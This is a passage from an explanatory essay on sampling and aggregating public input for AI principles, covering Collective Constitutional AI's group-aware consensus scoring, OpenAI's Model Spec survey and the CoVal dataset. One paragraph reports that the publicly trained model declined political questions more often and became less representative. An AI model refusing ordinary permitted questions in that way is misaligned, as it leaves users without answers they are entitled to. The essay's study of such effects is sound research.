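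Legitimacy is one reason to find that unacceptable. *Collective Constitutional AI* cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People may accept a rule they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it, and even an accurate prediction of how they would have voted doesn't give them that chance.

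Groups also have different stakes. In the bail example, both groups gave the same answers, but one would spend more time in jail. People who are likely to suffer from a system are often best placed to notice how it could hurt them. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that distributes donated food. Representatives of donors and recipients, delivery volunteers, and staff, a few dozen people in all, voted on how an algorithm should choose where donations go. They had a say because the decisions affected them or their work, and nobody had to show first that volunteers and recipients disagreed.

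The most practical reason to consult different groups, even when their answers barely differ, is that a survey can find agreement only on the questions it includes. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* could propose principles, and the final list included one about being "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's existing principles had no specific focus on accessibility. Disabled and non-disabled people might support this principle equally, in which case a survey that included it would find no group difference. But someone has to think of the principle first, and people who face accessibility problems every day are more likely to think of it.

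These arguments are strongest for giving every affected group a minimum number of places. The number can be much smaller than the hundreds or thousands that researchers need to measure a gap. Suppose 5% of a group's members know of a problem that designers have missed. The chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen members knows of it is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

With 59 people, the chance is about 95%, although they also need an opportunity to raise the problem. A sensible compromise is to reserve some interviews for each group the system could seriously affect, then use the rest where opinions are most divided.

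Including a group in the sample lets it raise an issue but doesn't give it much power, since 941 people can easily outvote 59. Freedman mentions a stronger standard called justified representation, which guarantees every sufficiently large group of stakeholders a voice in the outcome. To meet it, designers need a suitable voting rule as well as a balanced sample.

### How developers have used public input

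*Collective Constitutional AI* tested public input in a full training process. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company didn't track. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

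A clustering method divided participants into two groups by their votes, not their demographics. The researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

$$\text{consensus} = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B})$$

Statements were kept if they scored above about 0.72, where the score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates. If the groups are equally supportive, passing requires roughly 85% agreement in each. Suppose group A contains 80% of participants, and 95% of A and 60% of B agree with a statement. Overall support is 88%, but the score is only 0.57, so the statement fails. This rule protects a smaller group from principles that many of its members reject, but it can't add a principle that only the smaller group wants. It also excludes a statement that splits both groups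 60/40, which scores 0.36.

Participants mostly agreed. On a polarisation scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25, or about 87% against 13% if nobody passes. But many statements were broad, such as that the AI should be respectful, and few people would vote against that. The researchers also didn't settle what a model should do when two popular principles conflict, and people often disagree about such conflicts.

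The researchers then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The models were equally good at mathematics and language, but the public's model was less biased in a test covering nine social dimensions. Designers need tests like this to judge whether a system harms particular groups, because they examine the model's behaviour rather than the participants' opinions.

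The public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative, probably because it declined to answer political questions more often. So training on principles that nearly everyone accepts can make a model more cautious without making it better at representing people's disagreements.

The participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey on the Model Spec lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. All had to read English, which excluded most of the world's population. Each reviewed replies to 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably want different replies. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content,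 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average agreement rate of 80% could hide a poorly served group. If a tenth of the participants agreed with the rankings only half the time and the rest agreed 83% of the time, the average would still be 80%. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements between them to future research. It adopted some of the proposed changes to the Spec, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It didn't ask participants to check the final proposals, so it can't be sure that the changes reflect what they meant.

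In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues at OpenAI released more of what these participants had said. The full version of the dataset, CoVal, has about 15,000 criteria for good replies to 986 requests, including some that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps the compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, up to four per request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version says the reply should explain the Islamic context and another says it should avoid religious commentary unless asked, but the short version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

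The researchers tested the criteria on 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. In both groups, people preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one, the scores matched its order in about 75% of comparisons, so the criteria predicted the group's combined preference better than one person's. The work produced a dataset and a way to compare models. The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria, so other researchers can use it to study who disagrees and why.

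### Matching design choices to the evidence

The table shows different kinds of null result and the design choices each can justify. In every case, designers should still test how the finished system affects each group.

| Null result | What designers can justify | What they can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference in a small or noisy survey | Collecting more data and keeping quotas | Treating the groups as alike |
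| No difference among self-selected volunteers | Using the result as a description of similar volunteers | Applying it to the public without a better sample |
| No difference in scores from a questionnaire that may work differently in each group | Checking how each group understands the questions | Pooling the groups' scores |
| No difference on unfamiliar dilemmas or broad principles | One default for similar cases | Assuming agreement on contested topics |
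| No difference in a score averaged over many questions | Examining each question separately | One value target for all the questions |
| An equivalence test rules out a gap that matters, and nearly everyone in each group agrees | One default for everyone, and a sample without strict quotas for estimating the average | Excluding affected groups from proposing questions and principles |
| An equivalence test rules out a gap that matters, but each group is split, as in the 60/40 example | Presenting several views or letting users choose, without tailoring replies to demographics | Claiming that people agree, or discarding the minority's answers |
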